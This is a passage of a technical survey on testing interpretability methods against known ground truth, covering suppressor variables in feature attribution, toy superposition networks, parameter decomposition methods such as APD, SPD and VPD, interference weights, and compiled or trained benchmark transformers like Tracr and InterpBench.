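Permutation importance, the rise in average squared error from shuffling one feature's values across the data, gives x₂ 80% as much importance as x₁. The Shapley values add up to the output of 1 whether or not they use the correlation, and so do the scores from LRP and the pattern, so checking the total doesn't help decide which of them is right.

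*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a similar two-feature classification problem in which the noise only partly cancels. The pattern gives the suppressor exactly zero importance. The gradient, permutation importance and partial dependence plots (the average output as one feature varies) all give it some importance whenever the noise in the two features is correlated. So does pixel flipping, a deletion test that many researchers use to judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Deleting the suppressor makes the predictions worse, so an explanation that assigns it importance will look faithful.

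The argument's third premise is open to challenge. If the task is to recover the learned weights, the gradient does so perfectly, while the pattern has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with them. When the ideal weights are 1 and −10, the similarity falls to 0.10. Kindermans and colleagues accurately describe the gradient as showing how the model extracts the signal rather than what the signal is, so it would be odd to call that a failure of the gradient. The criticism applies better to DeConvNet, which was meant to show what input pattern had caused an activation.

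The second premise is plausible as a minimum requirement, but Kindermans and colleagues' results show that meeting it guarantees little. They developed two ways of estimating the signal for each neuron in a deep network. One uses a single pattern per neuron. The other uses separate patterns for inputs that switch the neuron on and inputs that leave it off, because a ReLU neuron's weights only have to cancel interference while the neuron is on. The two methods are identical on a linear model, and both solve the sensor example exactly.

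They then tried both versions on VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. They covered up patches of each photograph in order of importance and measured how quickly the network's confidence in its original answer fell. The version with two patterns per neuron did best by a large margin. The version with one pattern did worse than basic LRP and a version that treated the weights as the signal, and beat only a random order. A linear test couldn't have distinguished the one-pattern version from the two-pattern version. However, this comparison is a deletion test, and methods can score well on such tests by crediting suppressors.

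A separate experiment gives some evidence that suppression matters in deep networks. For each neuron in VGG-16, Kindermans and colleagues removed the estimated signal from the input and checked how well the remainder still predicted the neuron's output. In the higher layers, using the weights as the signal direction was not much better than using a random direction, while the learned patterns removed much more of the information. They infer that the neurons' weights mostly serve to cancel interference. The measure assumes their definition of a signal, so it doesn't test whether an explanation should show that signal.

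### An image test with known interference

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, extended the two-feature example to images of 8 × 8 pixels. They generated each image from the formula

x = λ₁ay + λ₂dρ + λ₃η.

Here y is the class, either −1 or 1, and a is a fixed signal pattern in the upper left and lower left of the image. The distractor pattern d covers the upper left and upper right, and its strength ρ varies at random from image to image. The last term, η, is noise correlated across pixels. A classifier can use the upper right to estimate the distractor's strength and then subtract the distractor from the upper left, which makes the upper-right pixels suppressors.

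The researchers varied the signal strength λ₁ from 0 to 0.08 in five steps and divided the remaining weight equally between the distractor and the noise. At each strength they made 100 data sets, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images. They trained linear classifiers by logistic regression. Validation accuracy was at chance with no signal and nearly perfect at the highest strength.

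Some of the explanation methods work only on neural networks, so the researchers implemented the classifier twice, once with a standard logistic regression program and once as a single-layer neural network trained with Adam. Neither version penalised the weights. In theory they should learn the same classifier, but their weights were highly correlated rather than identical, possibly because data this easy to classify may be separable, or nearly so, in which case the weights depend on the optimiser and on when training stops. Scoring methods on weight recovery would therefore require a separate answer key for each implementation. This test needed only one key because it came from the data, but some differences between methods could still be due to differences between the two models.

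The answer key marked a pixel as important if it had a statistical relationship with the class, meaning that the signal pattern was non-zero there. The researchers used two metrics, AUROC and PREC90. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen important pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unimportant one, so guessing gives 0.5. PREC90 is the share of pixels scoring above a threshold that are important, with the threshold set so that at least 90% of the unimportant pixels fall below it. PREC90 penalizes a method less than AUROC does for leaving out some important pixels, which is reasonable because a model may not need all of them.

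With no signal, every method performed at chance. The activation pattern, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and FIRM did best at medium and high signal strengths, and all four were nearly perfect at the highest strength. PatternNet and PatternAttribution are Kindermans and colleagues' extensions of the activation pattern to neural networks, and FIRM measures how the model's expected output varies with each feature. The plain correlation between each pixel and the model's output came next, but its results varied more. SHAP, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, were in the middle. LIME and two kinds of permutation importance levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.6. Anchors, which looks for a small set of features that is enough to fix the prediction, also did badly.

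In the maps of important pixels, the weights, the gradient and most of the other methods highlighted the upper right, which has no relationship with the class. Permutation importance and LRP gave it much more importance than the lower left, where the signal is free of the distractor. SHAP was set to take correlations into account, but it still highlighted the upper right in maps averaged over many images, which fits the score of 0.2 for x₂ in the table above. When the researchers removed the signal from the lower left, so that the distractor covered all the remaining signal, PREC90 fell sharply for the methods that suppressors affect.

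The activation pattern had a large advantage in this test because, as Wilming, Budding and colleagues point out, it is a consistent estimator of the signal pattern in their two-feature example. With enough data, it converges to the kind of answer that scores well. FIRM is the same as the activation pattern here, apart from a rescaling of each pixel. The results are therefore good evidence that the other methods don't show where the signal is, but weak evidence that the top-scoring methods explain models well. Another reason for doubt is that PatternNet's maps for individual images closely matched its average map and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain, which suggests that they mostly reflected the training data as a whole.

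### The same question on nonlinear problems

Wilming, Budding and colleagues doubted that solutions for the linear case would generally transfer to nonlinear ones. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) tested this with images containing tetrominoes, the shapes from the game Tetris, whose locations are the ground truth. One problem is linear and three are nonlinear. In one nonlinear problem, the shape multiplies the background instead of adding to it. In another, the shape moves and rotates from image to image, and in the third, the class depends on whether two shapes have the same sign. The benchmark covers 16 explanation methods and three architectures: a linear classifier, a fully connected network and a convolutional network.

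It also includes four baselines that don't use the model, among them random scores and edge detection. An edge detector will find the outline of a tetromino in any image, whether or not a classifier uses it. If a method's scores are no better than the edge detector's, they are not evidence that the method extracted any information from the model. A linear test with a smooth, fixed signal could easily miss this problem.

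As in the linear experiments, popular methods credited pixels that had nothing to do with the class. They often failed to do significantly better than random scores or edge detection. PatternNet did well on the linear problem but less well when the shapes moved and rotated, probably because there was no longer a fixed pattern for it to learn. Explanations could also differ greatly between architectures trained on the same problem. These differences might be errors or might reflect real differences in what the networks had learned, and a ground truth based on the location of the shapes can't distinguish between these possibilities.

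Even the definition of an important feature gets harder to apply. If the class depends only on whether two shapes have the same sign, and each sign is equally likely, then no single pixel is related to the class. The definition from the linear test would mark every pixel as unimportant, although the shapes together determine the class. Wilming, Budding and colleagues had already noted that the information in nonlinear problems may lie entirely in the dependencies between features.

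Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) report in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that PatternGAM and PatternLocal, newer extensions of the activation pattern, have improved results on nonlinear data but avoid crediting suppressors only under particular conditions. They consider benchmarks like these better for finding counterexamples than for validating a method, because no benchmark covers every realistic situation.

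### Choosing the answer key

The dispute over suppressors is largely about whether explanations should be true to the model or to the data. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues want a non-zero score to imply that the feature is statistically associated with the target. They argue that most uses of explanations require this, including checking a model against expert knowledge and looking for new scientific hypotheses.

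One of the group's examples is a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so it puts a weight on sex. A doctor who sees that weight may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease. An auditor may suspect discrimination, although the weight is there to remove the effect of sex from the output. But changing only the recorded sex in a patient's file would change the prediction, and an explanation that gave sex a score of zero would hide this.

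Chen and colleagues think the choice between the two kinds of Shapley values depends on the use. They tested both on a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they set the highest-ranked features to their average values, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further when the ranking came from Shapley values that ignore correlations. Those values were bound to produce larger falls on a linear model, because the Shapley value wⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) is exactly how much the log odds fall when feature j moves to its average.

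An experiment on the opposite case used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. The fitted model was a lasso, which sets many weights to zero and tends to pick just a few genes from each correlated group. Shapley values that use the correlations found more of the 40 genes, because they spread credit to genes that the model had left out. Switching to an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated genes, also helped, even with Shapley values that ignore correlations. The switch took seconds, while preparing the correlation-based Shapley values took six hours. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two kinds of Shapley values as a source of controversy.

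If a benchmark is meant to be true to the model, the right answer for x₂ in the sensor example is −1, and including suppressors makes the test better. When features are independent, a method can find the right ones just by measuring how each relates to the target. That shortcut fails on a suppressor, which has a large weight but no relationship with the target. A benchmark meant to be true to the data should instead give x₂ a zero. The correct answers are then the same for every model trained on that data, so a high score doesn't show that a method used any information from the model.

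An explanation can be true to the data without recovering the generating weights. Suppose testers draw x₁ and x₂ from a normal distribution with variance one and a correlation of ⅔, and then compute the labels as 3x₁ − 2x₂. The covariance between x₂ and the label is 3 × ⅔ − 2 = 0, so x₂ is independent of the label even though it helped to produce it. Wilming, Budding and colleagues consider such exact cancellation rather irrelevant in practice, and it may well be rare in real data, but an unlucky choice of correlation can produce it in a testbed. A test based on their definition would count x₂ as unimportant and penalise a method for returning −2, even though that is both the generating weight and the learned weight.

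## Small trained networks with an intended mechanism

All the answer keys so far have been about input features. A network with hidden layers also has internal parts, and some interpretability methods try to find them. Knowing the weights isn't enough to score such a method, because a tester can know every weight without knowing which ones work together. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on tasks that seem to have one natural solution and used the parts of that solution as the ground truth.

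### Storing five features in two dimensions

The best-known of these networks demonstrates superposition, which means representing more features than a layer has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues introduced it in 2022. It computes

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

With five features and two hidden dimensions, W maps five inputs to two numbers, and its transpose Wᵀ maps them back to five. Training pushes the output to match the input. Most features are zero on most inputs, and nonzero values lie between 0 and 1.

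Each column of W is the direction in which the hidden layer stores one feature. Five directions can't all be at right angles in a plane, and training often spaces them evenly, like the corners of a pentagon. Suppose each column has length 1. Neighbouring columns then have a dot product of 0.31, and the other pairs −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the five outputs before the bias are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 cancels the two small positive values and the ReLU removes the negative ones, so only feature 1 remains, at 0.69. (Longer columns would bring it back up to 1.)

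The scheme fails if features 1 and 3 are active together. Their outputs are then both zero, while feature 2, which is absent, gets an output of 0.31. Superposition therefore suits sparse data, where such pairs are rare. It also needs the nonlinearity, so no linear testbed can include it. Without the bias and the ReLU, the unwanted overlaps would stay in the output.

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) propose that this network has one mechanism per feature, a matrix that keeps that feature's column of W and has zeros everywhere else. When only one feature is active, replacing W with that feature's matrix barely changes the output. The five matrices add up to W. Each has rank one, meaning that it reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output, so none of them could be much simpler. Braun and colleagues call them reasonable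 candidates for the ground truth. This cautious wording is fair, because the argument depends on accepting their idea of what a mechanism is. Standard matrix factorisations such as singular value decomposition cannot recover all five matrices, because W has only two rows and they therefore return at most two parts.

### Parameter decomposition, loss by loss

Braun and colleagues used the network to test attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the first of the methods mentioned earlier that split a network's weights into parts. APD trains the parts with three losses. The first penalises any difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights. For the second, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters on the current input, runs the network with only the top k parts, and penalises any change in the output. The third penalises parts that have a high rank or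 spread over many layers.

The number k is hard to choose because it should match the number of parts the network uses, which is known only for toy models. If k is too high, APD has to use extra parts and spreads one mechanism over several of them, and if k is too low, it combines several mechanisms in one part. APD is also computationally demanding, because every part is as large as the whole network.

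Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced it with a method, SPD, that has no k. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which take up much less memory. For every piece, a very small network learns to predict an importance between 0 and 1 on each input. SPD trains the pieces and the importances together, using four losses:

1. The faithfulness loss is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces.
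2. The stochastic reconstruction loss multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, runs the network, and measures how far the output has moved. A piece with importance 1 stays whole, while a piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount.
3. A layerwise version does the same to one layer at a time, because shrinking pieces in every layer at once makes training noisy.
4. The importance loss penalises importances above zero. Without it, SPD could give every piece an importance of 1, and the random shrinking would never change anything.

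The random shrinking matters because two pieces may cancel each other out. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so SPD has to treat both as important.

Under these losses, the best decomposition of the linear model 3x₁ − 2x₂ is the whole model as a single piece. Its weight matrix has a single row, so it already has rank one, and one piece can handle every input. Splitting it into 3x₁ and −2x₂ gains nothing when one feature is active and raises the number of pieces needed from one to two when both are active.

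### How the two methods did

On the pentagon network, the parts that APD found pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 to the columns of W, but they were about 11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect that the missing weight leaked into the other parts. They also had to change how APD calculated importance to make it work on this network, and the change didn't help elsewhere. APD was less brittle on a larger version with 40 features in 10 dimensions. SPD's pieces had a cosine similarity of 1.000 on both versions, and their average lengths were within about 1% of the correct values. Given 20 pieces for the pentagon network, SPD used five and shrank the rest to almost nothing.

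Bushnaq and colleagues then made the problem harder by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, between W and Wᵀ. This adds a purely linear step that the network uses on nearly every input. Methods that explain a network's activations tend to split such a step into finer features as the number of available features grows. Parameter decomposition shouldn't, because with extra pieces the total would no longer match the original weights. SPD found the expected seven pieces, five for W and two for the identity matrix, while APD failed.

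The two pieces of the identity matrix always act together, so they count as one mechanism of rank two. Neither piece has any meaning alone, because infinitely many pairs of rank-one matrices add up to the identity. SPD doesn't group its pieces into mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped the pieces themselves, which was easy because they already knew the mechanisms, and they note that other networks will need an algorithm to do this.

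The next testbed was a network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. It takes 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and should output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each input xᵢ. A residual connection carries the inputs straight to the output, so the hidden layer only has to add the 100 ReLUs, but it has just 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation. The designers expected the weights going into the neurons to contain 100 mechanisms, one per input, each using several neurons that it shared with other mechanisms.

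Both methods found those 100 parts, but they disagreed about the weights coming out of the neurons. APD split these weights into about 100 parts, while SPD split them into 50 pieces that acted as a single block. The designers hadn't known which to expect. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that SPD was right and that APD had gone wrong because of a poor choice of k. Their reasons are sensible, since SPD's version matched the original network's weights more closely and none of its parts responded to a second input, as some of APD's did. Still, this part of the ground truth came from one of the methods under test. SPD also depends on its settings, and when Bushnaq and colleagues set the penalty on importance too high, it split the outgoing weights into roughly one piece per input, much as APD had. The reconstruction losses were high in that case, so a tester who didn't know the right answer would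 have had some warning.

Versions of the same network with two and three hidden layers were used to test whether the methods could find mechanisms that span layers. The table summarises the results.

| Network | Expected parts | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 | found, 11% too short | found |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40 | found, 7% too short | found |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions, with identity matrix | 5, plus a block of rank 2 | not found | found |
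| 100 functions, 50 neurons, one layer | 100 incoming, outgoing unclear | 100 incoming, about 100 outgoing | 100 incoming, one outgoing block |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, two layers | 100 incoming, spanning both layers | found, with more parts serving two inputs | found, with neuron contributions slightly too large |
| 102 functions, 51 neurons, three layers | 102 incoming, spanning all layers | too sensitive to its settings | found |

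SPD clearly beats APD here and needed less tuning. But in the last three rows, the "expected" column describes what the designers thought the network had learned.

### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

The network's low error was the evidence that it computed all 100 functions. A network with 50 neurons could compute one function per neuron and ignore the other 50 functions. When an ignored function's input is active, it is positive half the time, and ReLU(x)² then averages 1/3, so the average squared error is 1/6. With half the functions ignored, the average error per function is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network's error was lower than this, which seemed to require sharing neurons among functions.

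Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation in the side path. The network places its 100 inputs along fixed random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and reads its outputs along the same directions. Random directions in such a large space are nearly at right angles, but their dot products are typically around 0.03 in size rather than zero. Each output therefore picks up a little of every other input. Instead of x, the side path delivers (I − M)x, where I is the identity matrix and M contains these small overlaps with their signs reversed. The target is x + ReLU(x), so the neurons have to supply

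x + ReLU(x) − (I − M)x = ReLU(x) + Mx.

The designers had meant them to supply only ReLU(x). In effect, the training labels contained a second task, which was to undo the mixing.

Bhagat and colleagues rebuilt the network without the side path, trained it directly on ReLU(x) + Mx, and reproduced the original results. When they set M to zero, the network's error on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.083. When they replaced M with random matrices, the error fell as the typical size of the entries grew to about 0.03, then rose again. The original claim could still hold if the mixing merely helped training find a good solution, so they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without it. The error immediately returned to 0.083.

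How the network benefits from the mixing is still partly unknown. Its neurons mostly read and write within a 50-dimensional space that M determines. A network that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M alone also beat 0.083, but by less than the trained one. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that the experiments were single runs without error bars. The 0.083 baseline also assumes labels without mixing, so it isn't quite the right comparison for mixed labels. Neither objection gives the original claim much support, because the advantage disappeared on labels without mixing, where the baseline is correct.

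Braun and colleagues chose the new name "compressed computation" partly because they suspected that the network didn't depend on sparse inputs in the way that true computation in superposition should. But APD and SPD had both passed a test based on the assumption that the network contained 100 separate ReLU computations. The parts these methods found do match the way the weights connect each input to the neurons. This doesn't show that the methods can recover 100 functions from 50 neurons, because the network probably wasn't computing 100 functions.

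### Getting the intended behaviour

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) got much closer to the intended network by changing the loss. They set M to zero by removing the side path, and penalised the fourth power of each error instead of its square. Suppose a network can either get one function right and miss the other by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The squared errors add up to 1 for the first option and 1.28 for the second, so squared loss favours ignoring a function. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.82, so the new loss favours sharing.

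With squared loss, the network learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest, even without the side path, but with fourth-power loss it learned them all about equally well. To measure how unevenly the network learned the functions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the error across functions by its mean. This ratio is 1 if half the functions have no error and the other half all have the same error. It was 0.999 with squared loss and below 0.05 with every higher power they tried, from 2.5 to 8.

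They then worked out how the network does it. Each input switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. The incoming weights fall into two clusters, around 0.34 for the neurons in an input's set and around −0.02 for the others. The outgoing weights approximately invert this code. To check that the sets identify the inputs, the researchers moved the activations produced by one input to the neurons in another input's set. The largest output was then always the one for the second input.

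Given the list of sets, three numbers can replace all 10,000 weights: one incoming weight for neurons in the set, one for those outside it, and a scale for the outgoing weights. A network built this way has 1.13 times the loss of the trained network, while ignoring half the functions gives 28 times the loss. Codes that the researchers designed did about as well as the one the network learned. Neurons that serve more inputs have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation in individual weights, but the rest remains unexplained.

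Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use the network as a testbed for SPD and similar methods. It will be a much better testbed than the original because they examined what the network had learned before proposing it. Training a network towards a mechanism doesn't guarantee that the network learns it, just as generating data from the weights 2 and −3.4 doesn't guarantee that a half-trained linear model has those weights. A tester can check the linear model by reading its two weights. Here, checking took two further papers, and the second involved reverse-engineering the network by hand, which is what the methods under test are supposed to do.

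### Weights that nobody intended

Even when the designers are right about the mechanism, some of a network's weights may not belong to it. The pentagon network is supposed to copy each feature to its own output, so the matrix WᵀW, which connects the features to the outputs, should have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its off-diagonal entries are 0.31 and −0.81 because the features share two dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such entries interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, a note they describe as preliminary and low-confidence. They want to separate interference weights from real ones so that people can read a network's circuits directly from its weights.

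A weight's size is a poor guide to whether it belongs to the intended mechanism. The −0.81 is nearly as large as the intended 1, but it has no effect on the output when only one feature is active. Olah and colleagues built a second, more realistic toy model. It learns to imitate ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse random matrix chosen by the researchers, while passing 128 features through only 16 dimensions. The real weights and the interference then overlap in size, so no cut-off separates them.

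Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of interference. One is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal weights, which a network without superposition would have. The other counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't increase the loss. Both take too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model, so they compared measures that take less, such as a weight's size, its average effect on activations and how often it has any effect. The measures looked much more promising when scored by how much of the total benefit to the loss they kept than by how many real weights they found.

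A later Anthropic note reports that a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the circuit that the toy model was trained to implement. This supports that measure, but the comparison of measures that take less compute wasn't an independent test of it. Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001, so they judged the other measures by the effect on the loss. Scoring the weights against A, which they knew, would have been closer to the tests on linear models.

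That later note, Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), applied the idea to a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers rewrote the model as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They then measured a connection's effectiveness by how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness by how much the loss rises when they remove it.

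The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct connection from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection is harmful whenever it has any effect, though other parts of the model outweigh it. Ranking the connections from "IN" by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top and moves "E" to second place.

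The results for the whole model, reported in Transformer Circuits Thread, were less encouraging. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3, and almost all of the most effective connections were helpful. In the middle of the range, however, effectiveness didn't separate helpful connections from harmful ones. Nearly half of a random sample of connections had a positive average helpfulness. Even when the researchers counted only the clearest cases, the model had more helpful connections than original parameters. In the toy model, removing interference was supposed to leave a small circuit that people could read, but here it left tens of millions of connections. The researchers blame their choice of features rather than the measure, and suspect that a better choice would need fewer connections. They can't check this directly because a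 language model has no matrix A to compare against.

Interference also raises a question about parameter decomposition methods such as APD and SPD, which assume that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights. Olah and colleagues give the example of two features that both need doubling and share one dimension, with one stored in the positive direction and the other in the negative. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but if each feature had its own mechanism with a weight of 2, the total would be 4. One could treat the shared weight as a single mechanism, but Olah and colleagues think this is less natural when features share a weight only partly. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether parameter decomposition separates circuits from interference on a network where the interference is known.

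### A language model without an answer key

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues moved from toy models to the 67-million-parameter language model described earlier. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), extends SPD mainly by adding the adversary that sets how much to shrink each unimportant piece and a loss that penalises pieces the network uses often. This loss can change the correct decomposition even for a linear model. If x₁ and x₂ are never active together, SPD's losses are the same whether 3x₁ − 2x₂ stays whole or splits in two, but VPD's new loss is lower for the split.

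VPD divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. On average, 205 of them were important at each token. Nobody had designed this model's mechanisms, so the researchers relied on several indirect checks.

The first was whether the pieces could reproduce the model's behaviour. Shrinking the unimportant pieces at random raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, and removing most or all of their contribution raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02. These increases are larger than they look, because the original model had already reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training and 2.84 after 27%.

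One example shows why reproducing the output isn't enough. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.59. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces that raise this to 0.90 when most of the others are switched off. The six also have a plausible interpretation, in which some carry the information that a princess is female and others respond to "lost" as a word that often comes before a pronoun. But when the adversary chose how much of the remaining pieces to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005, because the six pieces left out most of the computation behind the prediction. A search that took the adversary into account kept 150 pieces, and even then the adversary could lower the probability to 0.44.

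The decomposition as a whole was only moderately robust. The KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions don't change, was 0.83 after the adversary had taken 20 steps and 40 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every attack, because an adversary can also exploit interference in parts of the network that aren't in use. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

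To check whether the pieces would make sense to people, the researchers also gave a language model several texts on which a piece was important and one on which it wasn't, and had it pick the odd one out. When they ignored importances below 0.1, VPD's pieces scored about as well as features from networks trained to imitate individual layers. A high score means that a piece responds to a coherent kind of text, but it doesn't establish that the piece is a separate mechanism.

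They also varied the number of pieces available, from half to four times the original. The number VPD used hardly changed, while the imitation networks used more features whenever more were available. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't make finer distinctions just because it has more pieces available.

Separate VPD runs on this model can find different pieces, which makes the results less reassuring. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that two runs from different random starting points had average best-match cosine similarities of only about 0.5. SPD's similarity of 1.000 on the toy models isn't directly comparable, because it measures agreement with the ground truth rather than between runs. Pieces can also differ between runs for harmless reasons, as the two pieces of the identity matrix show, but someone using a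 single run has no easy way to tell which differences are harmless.

Vigouroux and Sharkey had more consistent results with a version that explains only a chosen set of inputs. They applied it to two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Decomposing both lines together gave 77 pieces, and 69 closely matched pieces found from either line alone. On the compressed-computation network, their version recovered three of the 100 input mechanisms that earlier decompositions had found. This is a reasonable check of a method that needs less compute against one that needs more, but the earlier doubts about what the mechanisms compute still apply.

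When the correct mechanism isn't known, the most direct check is to edit a piece of the model and see whether the model changes as predicted. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a piece that is active at the start of emoticons and changed its output so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and the researchers say they chose this case because it looked easy.

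Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a harder test on a 12-layer model. They took two pairs of pieces, each with one piece specific to "numpy" and one specific to "pandas", and swapped the directions in which the two pieces write. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed. This is stronger evidence than reproducing the output, because the pieces were not trained to have this effect when swapped. It confirms the roles of only the four swapped pieces, out of 248 in that decomposition.

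## Networks whose weights are written by hand or compiled from a program

Researchers who trained toy networks chose a task, trained a network on it and hoped it had learned the mechanism they had in mind. A tester who writes the weights instead knows both their exact values and what each part of the network is for. However, a network built this way may look nothing like the networks that gradient descent finds.

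### Brain research on a microprocessor

This kind of test has a precedent in neuroscience. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard methods of brain research to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. The chip has about 3,500 transistors, and engineers understand its design completely. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the "behaviours" to be explained.

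One of the methods was the lesion study, in which researchers infer what a brain area does from what goes wrong without it. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling a transistor made no difference in nearly half of the cases, stopped all three games in nearly half, and stopped only some of the games in a few hundred. The transistors do generic jobs, such as a small part of adding two numbers, and none is specific to a game. Someone who didn't know the design might correctly observe that disabling a certain transistor stops only Donkey Kong, then wrongly infer that it is a "Donkey Kong transistor".

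Other methods found real but not very informative features of the chip. One statistical method, which summarises the activity of all the transistors in a few patterns, detected the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory.

How much this counts against the methods is debatable. A chip has few kinds of parts and little redundancy, so removing one part tends to break everything, and a method that does badly on a chip might do better on a brain. That defence works for some failures, but not for the inference behind the Donkey Kong transistor, which would be just as invalid in a brain or a neural network. A known system is most useful when testers can learn why a method failed and then consider whether the same reason applies to other systems.

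### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr, a tool that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues released in 2023, compiles programs into transformers, so the design of each network is known. A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, keeps a list of numbers for each token of its input. Attention heads move information between token positions, small networks called MLPs work on each position separately, and both add their results to the lists. Tracr's programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to attention heads and MLPs. Tracr computes the weights directly from the program, without training.

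One simple program computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. It first marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to the current position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | x | b | x |
| Is it an x? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share so far | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

In the compiled transformer, every variable has its own place in the list of numbers. An MLP reads the places that encode the token and writes the 0 or 1 into a place reserved for that mark. An attention head then gives equal weight to the current position and all earlier ones, and no weight to later ones. At position 3, the three attention weights are 1/3 each. The marks are 0, 1 and 0, so the head writes their average, 1/3, into another reserved place. Nearly all the model's other weights are zero.

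A compiled model is a better test than a linear model in some ways, because its program has several steps and moves information between positions. But each variable in a compiled model has its own direction, whereas trained networks often store more features than they have dimensions, as the pentagon network did. A compiled model also contains little besides the program, so a method could do well just by listing the non-zero weights. Lindner and colleagues partly address these problems by using gradient descent to compress compiled models into fewer dimensions, which forces variables to share space. Nobody wrote the compressed weights, so the tester has to check again what they do.

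### Training a network to carry a known circuit

InterpBench, a collection of small transformers by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), is a compromise between writing weights and training them. Each transformer is based on a known program, often one compiled by Tracr. The method assigns each of the program's variables to a component of an untrained transformer, then trains the weights by gradient descent, with extra losses that push each component to compute its assigned variable.

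In the program above, one component of the network might be assigned to carry the marks for x. Training runs the network on "a x b x" but replaces that component's activity with its activity on "a b b x". If the component carries the marks, the network should output 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the loss penalises any other output. A second loss penalises any change from the original output of 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 when the activity of components with no assigned role is replaced.

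The resulting weights come from gradient descent and look more natural than Tracr's, but the ground truth is coarser. A tester can read every weight but knows only which component carries which variable, not how the component's weights produce it. How well the working components are separated from the idle ones also depends on the training.

### How often the score picks the right circuit

A circuit is a set of a network's components and connections that supposedly performs a task. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by measuring its faithfulness, which is how closely the network's output matches that of the intact network when the signals on all other connections are replaced. When the true circuit is unknown, a high faithfulness score is often the main reason to believe in the proposed one.

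Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the faithfulness score can be trusted, using ten InterpBench models and four tasks on pretrained language models. For each InterpBench model, they made 150 to 180 alternatives to the known circuit by replacing anywhere from one to three quarters of its connections, keeping the total number the same. They computed faithfulness on 100 prompts from the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the intact model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured agreement, the share of the circuit's answers that matched the intact model's. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with higher faithfulness had lower agreement.

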